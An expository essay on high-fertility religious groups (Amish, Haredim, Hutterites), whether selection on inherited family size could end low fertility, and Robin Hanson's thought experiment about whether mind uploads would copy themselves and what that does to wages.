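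Amish fertility is hard to measure because American government surveys do not ask about religion. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) identified likely Amish households in a large national survey by their use of Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, and in some versions also by whether they lacked a telephone or lived on a farm. They also compiled 71 directories that Amish communities print for their own use, covering nearly 55,000 households. Both methods gave a total fertility rate of just over six, nearly four times the American average. Earlier research had found about six children for Amish women born in the 1950s, so the rate has changed little in half a century.

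The strictest groups seem to have the largest families. Among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who live on farms without telephones, Stone and colleagues found no sign that married couples limit births, although this sample was small. They found modest signs of it in the wider Amish population.

About 85 per cent or more of Amish children join the church as adults. In the past, 18 to 24 per cent left. Retention may have risen because the people most inclined to leave did so, making that inclination rarer in later generations. This explanation depends on how far such traits are inherited. Alternatively, outside society may have become less appealing to young Amish people.

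### Haredim

The Haredim follow Jewish religious law strictly, and many of their men study religious texts full-time for years after marriage. Unlike the Amish, they live mainly in cities. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) estimates that Israel had 1.31 million Haredim at the end of 2025, or 12.9 per cent of its population. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts the number at 1.45 million, up from 750,000 in 2009. The reports identify Haredim differently, but both show very fast growth.

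Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, while Israel was becoming a rich country. Regev and Miletzky connect the rise to the spread of full-time religious study and to the growing religious value of a large family. By 2020 fertility had fallen to 6.2, and it was still at that level in 2023. Regev and Miletzky suggest that cuts in child allowances, expensive housing, and women taking more demanding jobs contributed to the fall. Housing costs and women's careers have held down births in other populations too.

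Fertility in separate Haredi communities has varied even more. Among Sephardi Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East, it was about 7 in the 1950s, 4.9 by the end of the 1970s, 6.9 in 2003 and 5.3 in 2023. Among Hasidic Haredim, whose movement began in Eastern Europe, it rose from 4.0 in 1955 to 7.8 in 2003 and is now 7.0. High fertility in these communities can develop or disappear within a few decades.

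About 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave the community, while 1.5 per cent of other young Israeli Jews join it. The net loss reduces Haredi growth from 3.85 to 3.45 per cent a year.

### The arithmetic of outgrowing a majority

The table shows how fast each group has grown, using the population figures above, an estimate of 280,000 Amish in 2013, and Regev and Miletzky's growth rates for the Haredim.

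| Group and period | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hutterites, 1874–1990 | 3.7% | 19 |
| Hutterites, 1990–2024 | 1.8% | 38 |
| Amish, 1920–2013 | 4.3% | 16 |
| Amish, 2017–2026 | 3.1% | 22 |
| Haredim, 1970s to early 2000s | 4.3% | 16 |
| Haredim, 2025 | 3.45% | 20 |

Suppose a small group grows at a constant rate *r*₁ and the majority at a constant rate *r*₂. After *t* years, the small group is e^(*r*₁*t*) times its starting size and the majority is e^(*r*₂*t*) times its own, so the ratio of the small group to the majority has been multiplied by e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)*t*). This factor depends only on the difference between the growth rates, so a small group can catch up with a growing majority or a shrinking one.

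A group that is 0.1 per cent of the population and doubles every 20 years would equal a majority of constant size after about 200 years. The majority starts with 999 people for each member of the group, and ten doublings multiply the group by 1,024. The Amish are in roughly this position, at a little over 0.1 per cent of the American population.

| Years | Group's share of the population |
|---|---|
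| 0 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 140 | 11% |
| 180 | 34% |
| 200 | 51% |
| 240 | 80% |

Halfway through the time it takes to reach parity, the group is still only about 3 per cent of the population and might seem unimportant. Its starting size makes little difference, since a group one-tenth as large would need only about 66 more years to catch up. The majority's growth rate matters more. Catching up would take about 280 years if the majority grew by 1 per cent a year, and about 174 if it shrank by half a per cent a year.

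The Haredim are gaining on a faster-growing majority. Other Israeli Jews grow in number by about 1.5 per cent a year, so although the Haredi population doubles every 20 years, the ratio of Haredim to other Israeli Jews doubles only every 36 years. At constant rates, the two groups would be equal in size in about 85 years.

Retention enters the calculation once per generation. If women have six children on average, there are three children per adult, counting both sexes. If 85 per cent stay, each member is replaced by 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 members in the next generation, before deaths. Amish mothers are about thirty years old at an average birth, according to directory figures from Stone and colleagues. A population that multiplies by 2.55 every thirty years doubles every 22 years, which is almost exactly how fast the Amish have grown since 2017.

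A group with six children per woman could see nearly two-thirds of them leave and still not shrink. Smaller families did far more than departures to slow the Hutterites' growth. The Hutterites kept 98 per cent of their children into the 1970s, and Nolt thinks their retention is now similar to that of the Amish, who keep 85 to 90 per cent. A fall in retention from 98 to 85 per cent would reduce growth by only about half a percentage point a year, while a fall from ten children per woman to 4.8 would reduce it by about 2.4 points.

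### Kaufmann's prediction

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann applied this reasoning to religion as a whole in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010). Religious people have more children than secular people, and the strictest believers have the most. Kaufmann argued that strict groups also keep enough of their children in the faith for this advantage to build up, so religious people would become a growing share of the population. He expected this to happen among American evangelicals, Mormons and Hispanic Catholics, Muslims in Europe and the Middle East, and the Amish, the Haredim and several other small groups.

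Most of these groups have since lost much of their advantage. Kaufmann quoted a projection by the sociologist Rodney Stark that there would be 63 million Mormons by 2080 if their numbers grew by 30 per cent a decade. Between 2010 and 2020, the church's own membership count rose by only 18 per cent, from 14.1 to 16.7 million. The church added 121,000 children in 2010 but only 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. Fertility in Utah, where about two-thirds of people are Mormon, has dropped below the replacement rate.

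The total fertility rate overstated how many children Hispanic women in the United States would have, because women often have a child soon after they immigrate, which temporarily raises the rate. In the 1990s and 2000s the rate was between 2.6 and 3, but these women ended up with 2.2 to 2.6 children on average. Hispanic fertility has since fallen below replacement, and fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers now call themselves Catholic. Evangelical Protestants are less common among younger Americans than among older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were growing through large families.

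Two of the smaller European groups have done little better at keeping large families. The Laestadians, a strict Lutheran movement in Finland, had about 5.5 children per woman in the 1980s. By 2020 the rate in Larsmö, a town where many of them live, was between 3 and 3.5. In Urk and Staphorst, two strongly Calvinist towns in the Netherlands, births have been flat for thirty years. That is better than the Dutch average, but it gives little sign that these groups will come to dominate the population.

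Kaufmann was right that religious people have more children. His mistake was mostly about how many of those children stay religious. Suppose a country begins with equal numbers of religious and secular people. Religious women have 2.5 children and secular women 1.6, but 30 per cent of religious children become secular and no secular children become religious. For every 100 people who start in each group, the next generation will have about 88 religious people and 118 secular ones. The religious share of the population falls even though religious women had over 50 per cent more children. Something like this happened in France, where religious families have had more children for over two centuries and the country has become much less religious.

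The prediction has been more accurate within religions. Moderate believers often leave religion, so strict believers become a larger share of those who remain. The religious share of the world's population may also rise, as Kaufmann expected, but mostly because sub-Saharan Africa is very religious and growing quickly, while East Asia is much less religious and has very few births. His book largely overlooked this reason.

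### Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson accepts that most such groups fail, but thinks the few exceptions will come to dominate. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords* he forecasts that world population will soon fall fast, and that innovation will slow as the economy shrinks, unless full artificial general intelligence or an end to ageing comes first. He thinks births would most likely recover through the growth of groups like the Amish, which would eventually replace the culture around them. In an earlier post, *The Insular Fertile Future*, he considered other ways out, including faster genetic evolution, a shift in global culture and cheap robots that could help raise children, but called them "faint hopes".

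Hanson explains these groups' large families by their insularity, or how much they keep apart from others. Nations once had very different cultures, yet nearly all of them adopted small families as contact between them increased. A group that wants to keep large families therefore probably also has to limit its members' contact with outsiders. The Amish do this by restricting cars, phones, the internet and outside schools. Hanson expects some insular groups to fail by drifting too close to the mainstream, as he thinks the Mormons did.

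The two kinds of Hutterite settlers fit this account well. They had the same religion and arrived in the same decade, but those in colonies multiplied more than a hundredfold while those on family farms disappeared as a group. The most committed families may have chosen the colonies, however, which weakens the comparison. The Haredim fit the account less well. Their fertility has fallen only moderately, although the share who use the internet rose from 28 per cent in 2008 to 69 per cent in recent years, according to Cahaner and Malach.

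*I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, a blog post replying to Hanson, argues more bluntly that these groups have large families because they keep women at home and give them little education. That cannot fully explain their fertility either. Among Haredi women, 81 per cent have jobs, and 77 per cent of Haredi girls took at least one of Israel's school-leaving exams in 2022–23, yet Haredi women have more than six children on average. Conversely, Saudi Arabia kept women under the legal control of male guardians for decades and restricted contraception until 1996, but its fertility fell to about the replacement rate.

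The more serious objection is that these groups may grow quickly only while they are small. One reader told Hanson that America could not hold 300 million Amish people in small rural communities, and that they would run out of land or have to move to cities, where contact with mainstream culture would reduce their fertility. Land is already a problem in places such as Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and the Amish subgroups with the fewest farmers also have the lowest fertility and retention. Still, the Amish depend less on farming than this objection suggests. Only about 37 per cent of the Pennsylvania Dutch speakers in the survey that Stone and colleagues used live on farms, yet the group as a whole has about six children per woman. The Haredim had even larger families in crowded cities, so city life does not rule out high fertility.

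Dependence on the rest of society seems harder to escape. The Amish are exempt from keeping their children in school until sixteen, serving in a military draft and paying into social security, according to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*. A large country can easily grant such exemptions to one person in a thousand. The Haredim rely on more expensive arrangements. Only 54 per cent of Haredi men have jobs, and Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably explains why the number of men in full-time religious study grew by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023. Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households.

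There are now almost seven other Israelis for each Haredi person, but if the Haredim were half the population there would be only one, so supporting a Haredi person would cost each outsider nearly seven times as much. Conflict over this has already begun, especially over military service. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports an Israel Democracy Institute estimate that Haredim will make up 40 per cent of those eligible for the army by 2050. The institute also thinks national output could be 10 per cent lower if they do not integrate. Other Israelis may well stop paying long before the Haredim are a majority. Haredi births fell after earlier cuts in child allowances.

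A majority can also restrict a growing group directly. In 1942 the Canadian province of Alberta passed a law that severely limited new Hutterite colonies, and Hutterites founded colonies in other provinces instead. Hanson worries that a declining but still powerful society might force insular groups to adopt more of its culture. He also concedes that these groups would face obstacles to running a whole economy and defending themselves.

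### How long an advantage lasts

The 200-year calculation assumes that the small group keeps its full growth advantage. If the advantage started at the same level but halved every 50 years, the group's size relative to the majority would grow about twelvefold and then level off, with the group at 1.2 per cent of the population. If the advantage halved every 100 years, the group would level off at about 13 per cent. To ever match the majority in size, it would need an advantage that took at least 138 years to halve.

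No group in these records has yet kept an advantage for that long. The Amish come closest, with about a century of rapid growth. Their advantage has widened recently because American fertility has fallen while theirs has hardly changed. The Haredi advantage grew for about fifty years and has been shrinking for twenty. Regev and Miletzky calculate that Haredim will be about 23 per cent of Israel's population in 2065 if their fertility stays at 6.2, and 18 per cent if it averages 5. An official projection had put the figure at 32 per cent.

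These three groups also make a lasting fertility advantage look more common than it is, because researchers chose them for having kept large families so long. A list drawn up a few decades ago might have included the Mormons and the Laestadians. But Hanson's forecast requires only one group to succeed. If that group kept its advantage for several centuries and found a way to support itself as it grew, it could come to outnumber everyone else.

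In 1950 the Hutterites seemed very likely to keep having large families. Married women had about ten children each, nearly all of those children stayed in the community, and the Hutterites lived apart in colonies they ran themselves. Within about forty years their fertility fell by half, even though most of their children remained Hutterites.

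## Inherited family size: whether selection would end low fertility

If people with many children tend to have children who also want many, such families will make up more of each generation, in whole populations as well as in small groups like the Hutterites. Average fertility should then rise even if no family changes its habits. Some researchers have therefore concluded that low fertility is temporary. But births began to fall in France about 250 years ago, and selection has not visibly reversed the decline there or anywhere else.

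### How selection would raise fertility

Suppose four women have no children, one child, two children and five children. They average two each, but five of their eight children belong to the largest family, so the average child comes from a family with 3.75 children. If all the children had as many children as their parents did, the next generation would average 3.75 each. If their parents' family size had no effect, the average would stay at two. If each additional sibling raised a person's own number of children by 0.2, the average would rise to 2.35.

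Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, derives the general rule. If nothing else changes, average fertility rises each generation by

*b* × *V* / *m*

where *m* is the average number of children, *V* is the variance (a measure of how much families differ in size), and *b* is the number of extra children a person has for each extra child their mother had. In the example, *V*/*m* is 1.75. Selection has no effect if all families are the same size or if *b* is zero.

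Genes could make *b* positive by affecting, for instance, when girls reach puberty or how much people want children. Upbringing could do the same, and the rule applies to both.

### How strongly family size carries over

Researchers have compared the family sizes of parents and children since the 1890s. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that the earliest figures, for the British upper classes, were correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers and daughters. (A correlation of 0 would mean that a mother's family size did not help predict her daughter's, and 1 that it predicted it perfectly.) *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds correlations of about 0.12 to 0.15 in France. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* finds that the correlation is also positive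 but usually small in developing countries.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with other twins, who share about half. If identical twins are more alike in family size, genes are probably part of the reason. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, review twin and family studies from modern populations and put the heritability of fertility at 0.2 to 0.4. Studies based on DNA data tend to give lower figures, partly because they miss rare genetic variants. In a sample of 4,602 Dutch women, *No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture between reproductive life-history traits* estimates 0.13 for number of children, but this is so uncertain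 that the true value could be zero. Its estimate of 0.24 for age at first birth is more certain.

The heritability of family size can change quickly. Among Danish women it was close to zero before the demographic transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. When nearly all couples have as many children as they can, a gene that makes people want children has little effect on family size, but it matters much more once couples can choose. In France, however, the link between parents' and children's family sizes was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s, while most studies of other rich countries have found it stable or rising.

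High heritability would not prevent average fertility from falling. Heritability describes why people in one population differ from each other, and a change that affects all of them, such as pensions or new schools, can halve everyone's fertility without changing why they differ.

### An island where selection may have been fast enough to see

Thirty families settled on Île aux Coudres, an island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec, between 1720 and 1773. Their descendants mostly married one another, and church registers recorded their births, marriages and deaths in unusual detail. *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection* (Milot, Mayer and colleagues, 2011) used these registers to study women who married between 1800 and 1939. The islanders were alike in religion, schooling and wealth, which made it easier to separate genetic differences from social ones.

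Over those 140 years, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22. Couples did not use birth control, so women who started earlier generally had more children, and selection favoured an early start. To find out how much of the change was genetic, Milot and colleagues estimated each woman's breeding value, the part of her age at first birth that she could pass on through her genes. They used a statistical model to infer this value from how closely sisters, cousins and more distant relatives resembled each other. They then compared the trend in breeding values with simulations in which genes spread or disappeared purely by chance.

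They did this for two samples. The smaller one left out families with unusually long gaps between births, because those couples might have spent time away from the island.

| | 572 women | 363 women |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of age at first birth | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Fall in age at first birth due to genes | 2.95 years | 1.74 years |
| Probability of so large a genetic trend by chance | 0.9% | 5.8% |
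| Children per woman who lived to 15, first and last groups | 4.7 and 7.9 | 6.3 and 10.6 |
| Heritability of that number of children | 0.04 | below 0.01 |

Only the larger sample shows a genetic trend clearly larger than chance would produce, and the estimates are imprecise. In the smaller sample, the heritability of age at first birth could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.73. Better food might also have made girls mature earlier. Milot and colleagues doubt this because child survival did not improve, as it should have with better food. Families might instead have passed down a custom of marrying young. That should have made sisters more alike than their genes alone would, and the model showed almost no such effect. Still, a custom that follows family lines for several generations can look much like a genetic effect in this kind of analysis.

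*Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* (Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by members of the same team, suggests that the change affected the island's growth. It found that age at first birth explained 15.9 per cent of the differences in how much individuals contributed to population growth over 108 years, and attributed 6.1 percentage points of this to genes.

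If the estimates are right, selection can change the age at which people have children within about five generations. The estimates are weaker evidence about modern low fertility, because these women were not choosing to have small families and the number of children they had was hardly heritable. Selection does not always produce such a change. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* describes a population in which selection strongly favoured early births for 350 years, yet people kept having their first child relatively late, possibly because couples had to save enough money before they could marry.

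### A forecast in which nothing else changes

Collins and Page calculated how heritable fertility would affect the world's population. They started from the United Nations' projection method, which assumes that a country's fertility will vary around a fixed long-term average once its transition is complete. They replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation, which farmers and biologists use to predict how fast selection changes a trait. The equation has the same form as Vogl's rule, with heritability in place of *b*.

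They assumed a heritability of 0.3 and a Poisson distribution of family sizes, in which the variance equals the average. *V*/*m* is then 1, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or one extra child per woman every century if generations last thirty years.

| | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
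| North American fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

Most of the difference comes from countries that already have low fertility, because selection has the most time to act there. In the model, the chance that world population will stop growing this century is less than 5 per cent.

Assuming a heritability of 0.3 probably overstates the speed of selection, because Vogl's rule uses the observed link between the family sizes of parents and children, which is weaker. With the French figure of 0.12 to 0.15 and the same variation in family size, fertility would rise by about half a child per century. Vogl similarly estimates that in developing countries where fertility had fallen below three, the extra weight of large families raised it by only about 4 per cent, or roughly a tenth of a child.

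The forecast also assumes that no new cause of low fertility will appear, though Collins and Page acknowledge that one might. The evidence so far is against this assumption. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) had proposed that the rise in rich countries' birth rates in the 2000s was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement. Fertility then fell in almost all of those countries. The 2018 forecast has world fertility declining to 2.21 by the end of the century, but in 2024 the UN estimated that it had already fallen to 2.25.

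Between 2010 and 2023, selection at Collins and Page's rate would have raised Sweden's fertility by 0.13 children, but fertility fell by 0.54. Selection may still have been operating at that rate, but other factors would then have lowered fertility by 0.67 children, about five times as much as selection raised it.

### New reasons to have small families

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled both the fall in births and a possible recovery. In their model, people inherit preferences from their parents but can copy their way of life from anyone they meet. As Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 80 per cent of people in the model would initially prefer a life with few children, but all have large families because nobody has shown them an alternative. Once a few people adopt a small-family lifestyle,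 it spreads quickly among those already inclined towards it, and fertility drops.

The other 20 per cent keep having large families, and their children inherit the preference. Over the generations their descendants become the majority, so fertility rises again. If parents pass on their preferences faithfully and only one new lifestyle ever appears, low fertility is temporary.

In a second version, people have several preferences, inheritance is less exact, and new small-family lifestyles keep appearing. Someone whose grandparents had no interest in the first of these lifestyles may be attracted to the fourth. Descendants of large families therefore keep switching to smaller ones, and low fertility can last as long as new lifestyles keep appearing.

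This resembles rich countries, where the recent fall in births seems to have different causes from the first fall. Collins and Page suggest, however, that people may become harder to influence. Those who still have large families today do so despite contraception, careers and very low child mortality, so their descendants might respond only to a very different kind of change. That is plausible, but the fall in births in rich countries since 2010 is some evidence against it.

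### Losses from large families

In Kolk and colleagues' model, fertility stays low only if new lifestyles keep appearing. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that a population can shrink forever without new lifestyles. Its model has only two types of women, one with more daughters than replacement requires and one with fewer. Some daughters of each type switch to the other.

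In the simplest version, daughters switch only from large families to small ones. If high-type women have *F* daughters on average and a share *p* of these keep their mothers' habits, each high-type woman leaves an average of *pF* high-type daughters. When *pF* is below 1, the high type dies out and the population shrinks, even though high-type women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

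To see how much depends on *p*, suppose that 20 per cent of women have three children and the rest average 1.6. Half the children are girls and they all survive, so replacement is exactly two children per woman. The high type then needs to keep at least two-thirds of its daughters to replace itself.

| Daughters who keep the large-family habit | Average fertility at start | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | Population after 10 generations (start = 1) |
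|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.88 | 2.79 | 2.99 | 11.6 |
| 80% | 1.88 | 2.24 | 2.38 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 0.4 |

In all three cases, daughters from large families have more children on average than daughters from small ones. A researcher would find a positive correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes each time, but could not tell from that alone whether the population would grow or shrink.

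Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters can switch type in either direction. High-type women have 1.2 daughters, 80 per cent of whom stay high-type. Low-type women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-type. This population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation. Raising the 80 per cent to 82 would be enough to make it grow.

Whether the losses continue depends on why daughters leave. If each daughter has the same chance of leaving in every generation, the losses never stop. But if some families are more inclined to leave than others, and pass on that inclination, the most inclined will leave first and retention among the rest will rise. A population just below the threshold could then cross it. This can't happen if switching rates are fixed, although Arenberg and colleagues note that decline continues even under changing rates if *pF*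 stays below 1.

Their other argument is that today's high-fertility groups may also fall below replacement. They studied women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, which have 60 per cent of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell from earlier to later cohorts in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, defined by region, religion, schooling and whether the women lived in a city. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but fertility fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

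These figures show that high fertility usually falls, though most of the groups started far above replacement, and the decline might stop before they reach it. At least one group, the Amish, is far from the threshold, with *pF* around 2.5 if those who stay also continue to have large families. The model allows for such groups but cannot establish whether they will last.

### Why 250 years have not been enough

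Selection has had little time to act on low fertility, at most 250 years. Births began to fall about eight generations ago in France, five in most of Europe, and only two in South Korea.

Selection was also weak when births first started to fall. Vogl used surveys from 40 developing countries to compare women's family sizes with their mothers'. Among the earliest women in the data, those with more brothers and sisters often had fewer children than other women. Education probably explains this. Before the transition, better-off and more educated parents had more children than the poor and educated them better. When educated women became the first to choose small families, many of them came from the largest families. The families that had been growing fastest were therefore among the first to shrink. The usual positive link between a woman's family size and her mother's appeared only later,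 when educated parents had small families and educated children who did the same.

People can also learn from friends, teachers and strangers, which spreads habits much faster than inheritance does. In one of the models Colleran reviews, a preference for contraception spreads even against strong selection for large families, if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. In another, births do not fall where learning from peers is limited, which fits the isolation of groups like the Amish. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, add that low death rates help small-family habits spread. When people live longer, generations replace each other more slowly, so a habit has more time to pass between people before differences in family size take effect. Their result depends on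 people with few children having more social influence than people with many.

Selection may not be favouring a stronger wish for children. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) studied 409,629 British people using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings and better health had fewer children, but among older parents the pattern was reversed. We would expect roughly this result if people with better-paid work lose more income by having children early. This selection depends on the labour market, so the same genes might no longer be associated with large families if careers changed.

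### Retention and speed

Whether selection ends low fertility depends first on retention, the share of children who stay in their parents' group. If replacement is two children per woman, a group that averages 2.5 must keep more than 80 per cent of its children to grow. If no group does, selection can still raise average fertility somewhat, but the population will keep shrinking. Human retention seems to be low outside isolated religious communities. It could be far higher among copyable minds, because a copy starts with its original's opinions.

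The second quantity is the speed of selection relative to social change. If nothing else changed, selection would take about 70 years to raise fertility from 1.4 to 2.1 at Collins and Page's rate, and about 150 years at the rate that the French correlations imply. The fall in Sweden's fertility between 2010 and 2023 would cancel more than 50 years of selection at the faster rate and about 120 at the slower one. Unless falls of that size become much rarer, selection will not bring fertility back to replacement.

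## The upload lawyer: which causes of low fertility would apply to copying

Selection acts on differences in how often minds copy, which come from individual choices. Robin Hanson worked through one in his 1994 Extropy essay. Someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether the world contains more minds like hers. She would keep everything that only one person can have, such as her job, her spouse and a painting she owns. The copy would have her memories and legal skills but would otherwise start from scratch.

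### The lawyer's minimum income

Hanson supposed that she would agree to a copy if she thought it would find its life worth living. Suppose the copy's hardware costs 40 a month and she wants it to have at least 20 a month to live on. Her minimum income for agreeing to a copy is then 60 a month. If contract lawyers earn 200 a month, a copy would have 160 left after paying for its hardware, eight times the 20 she requires.

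At that wage the copy hardly needs a benefactor, because it could borrow the price of its machine and use the 40 to repay the loan and pay for electricity. Savings would help if wages were lower. If the lawyer gave her copy 1,000 to invest at 1 per cent a month, it would earn 10 a month in interest and could manage on a wage of 50.

Real hardware costs are very uncertain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a best guess that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 a year at the time. With a higher estimate of 10^16, the cost would be $150,000 a year. An upload might need much more computing than either estimate, because it would imitate the brain cell by cell instead of doing the same job more efficiently. But hardware keeps getting cheaper, and according to the paper, costs could fall ten- to a hundredfold within 10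 to 20 years.

Each copy also competes with its original for work. In the table below, clients spend 600,000 a month on contract lawyers whatever the wage, so they hire more lawyers as the wage falls. A rival upload is willing to let its copies live on only 5 a month, so the rival's minimum income is 45.

| Monthly wage | Lawyers with work | Left after hardware | The lawyer | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
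| 200 | 3,000 | 160 | Copies | Copies |
| 100 | 6,000 | 60 | Copies | Copies |
| 60 | 10,000 | 20 | Stops | Copies |
| 45 | 13,333 | 5 | Has stopped | Stops |

One extra lawyer would lower a wage of 200 by only about 0.07, so competition gives her almost no reason to refuse. Her copies would reason as she did, and if they all kept copying, the wage would fall to 60. She would stop there, but the rival would go on until the wage reached 45. Her copies would then have to live on 5 a month or leave the profession. More lawyers than ever would have work, and Hanson expected a large share of them to be copies of a single upload. He thought a few willing copiers could push wages down this far, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up.

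Talent would not protect the lawyer's pay. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, that copying would make the most skilled workers as plentiful as any others. An upload economy would therefore employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours.

Wages would take time to fall, since new lawyers have to find clients and learn each job. The fall also depends on how much demand grows. The basic argument for falling wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is that workers multiply while something else essential to production stays scarce. If the economy grew as fast as the number of lawyers, their wages might not fall at all. Hanson thought a large family of copies would be at a disadvantage in creative work because its members would think too much alike.

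A family of copies could try to keep wages up by copying less, and Hanson expected some families to centralise the decision for this reason. If one family held every job in the example, another copy would cost it 40 in hardware and add nothing to its income, because clients would still spend the same total. But at a wage of 200, a family with less than 80 per cent of the jobs would gain from another copy, because workers outside the family would bear enough of the loss from lower wages.

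A rich upload lawyer and a poor one with the same minimum income would make the same decision about copying, because the copy lives on its own earnings. Wealth could reduce copying only by raising that minimum or by giving the original other reasons to refuse.

### Children and copies compared

As human societies grew richer, several changes led people to have fewer children. Most of these changes would not lead an upload to make fewer copies.

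| Cause of smaller human families | Would it apply to copying? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of raising and schooling | Mostly not | A copy starts as a trained adult |
| Mothers' time and pay | No | The original can keep working |
| Fewer child deaths | No | A copy has no dangerous infancy |
| Less need for children's labour and support | Partly | Copies can pay their original, but a rich original needs the money less |
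| Better contraception | No | Sex does not produce copies |
| Fewer couples | Mostly not | A mind can copy alone |
| Dividing an inheritance | Yes | Copying a mind does not copy its savings |
| Rivalry over children's prospects | Possibly | Originals might want fast or rich copies |
| Norms and other priorities | Possibly | Uploads would begin with human attitudes |

Schooling may be the most important difference. *The Demographic Transition* (Galor 2011) concludes that rising demand for educated workers was the main trigger of the fall in births. But while parents pay for each child's schooling, any number of copies can share one original's training. Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single upload as a good lawyer and then make a billion copies. Training that costs 120,000 adds that full amount to the cost of a single copy, but only 120 per copy if a thousand are made. Expensive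 training would therefore be a reason to make more copies. When the law changed, one upload could take the new course and copy itself again, although the older copies would be out of date.

The cost of parents' time also works differently. Hannusch and Yum (2026), in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice*, begin with a model in which children take up time that parents could spend earning. With the simplest preferences, parents devote a fixed share of their time to children, whatever their wage. If that share is 10 per cent and each child takes 5 per cent, they have two children. A higher wage gives parents more money but also increases the earnings they give up for each child, and the two effects cancel out. The model predicts that richer parents have fewer children only with a further assumption, such as a basic level of consumption that people have without working.

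A copy costs money but takes hardly any of its original's time. If an upload with the same preferences spends a share *s* of its income on copies, and each copy costs *k*, it can support *s* × income / *k* copies, even if the copies earn nothing. At 10 per cent of income and 40 per copy, an income of 4,000 supports ten copies, and doubling the income doubles the number. Some very rich parents are already in a similar position. Hannusch and Yum cite work by Bar and colleagues, who found that among American households with very high incomes, fertility rises with income because they can pay others to look after their children.

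Having a child can also require a partner's agreement. In a model by Doepke and Kindermann that Hannusch and Yum describe, either partner can refuse. A mother who expects to do most of the work may do so even when the couple would benefit overall, because the father cannot credibly promise to compensate her later. An upload that copied alone would need nobody else's agreement. But the lawyer's copy would remember a marriage that only the original was still in, which might be a good reason not to make the copy. Hanson suggested that people who work well together might copy themselves as a team. A married couple could do the same, though each partner would then have a veto again.

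### A few rich copies or many poor ones

Even if an upload could copy its skills for free, it would still have to divide its savings among the copies. Suppose the lawyer has 24,000, invested at 1 per cent a month. A reserve of 6,000 would earn 60 a month, enough to support one mind if it lost its work. She could make three copies and give each of the four minds that reserve, or make 23 copies and leave each of the 24 minds with 1,000. French parents faced a similar choice under the inheritance law introduced after the Revolution.

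Long lives could make savings more important. In one of Hannusch and Yum's models, people who pay for their own old age save more and have fewer children when they expect to live longer. An upload would not grow frail, but it might have to pay for hardware for centuries, and its skills could lose their value in that time. It might well decide not to copy itself if splitting its savings would leave every copy financially insecure.

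An upload could also give a copy more by running it faster. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, 400 a month would pay for either ten copies at ordinary speed or one at ten times that speed, and the total work done would be about the same. The single fast copy could master a complicated case before a deadline, while ten ordinary copies would be more useful for attending ten meetings at once. Speed does not affect a copy's earnings the way schooling affects a child's, so there is no clear reason to expect richer uploads to choose fewer, faster copies.

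Uploads might make fewer copies if they competed over status, as South Korean parents do through tutoring. Hannusch and Yum give a simple model of such rivalry. Suppose parents put a weight of 0.5 on their own consumption, 0.4 on the number of children and 0.1 on how well educated their children are. If parents count only the part of their child's education that exceeds half the typical level, they have a third fewer children than if they made no comparison. Uploads that compared the speed or wealth of their copies in this way would also make fewer of them. But status could also come from having many copies. Hanson thought large families of similar workers might find it easier to build a reputation in a trade like contract law, presumably because clients who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the others.

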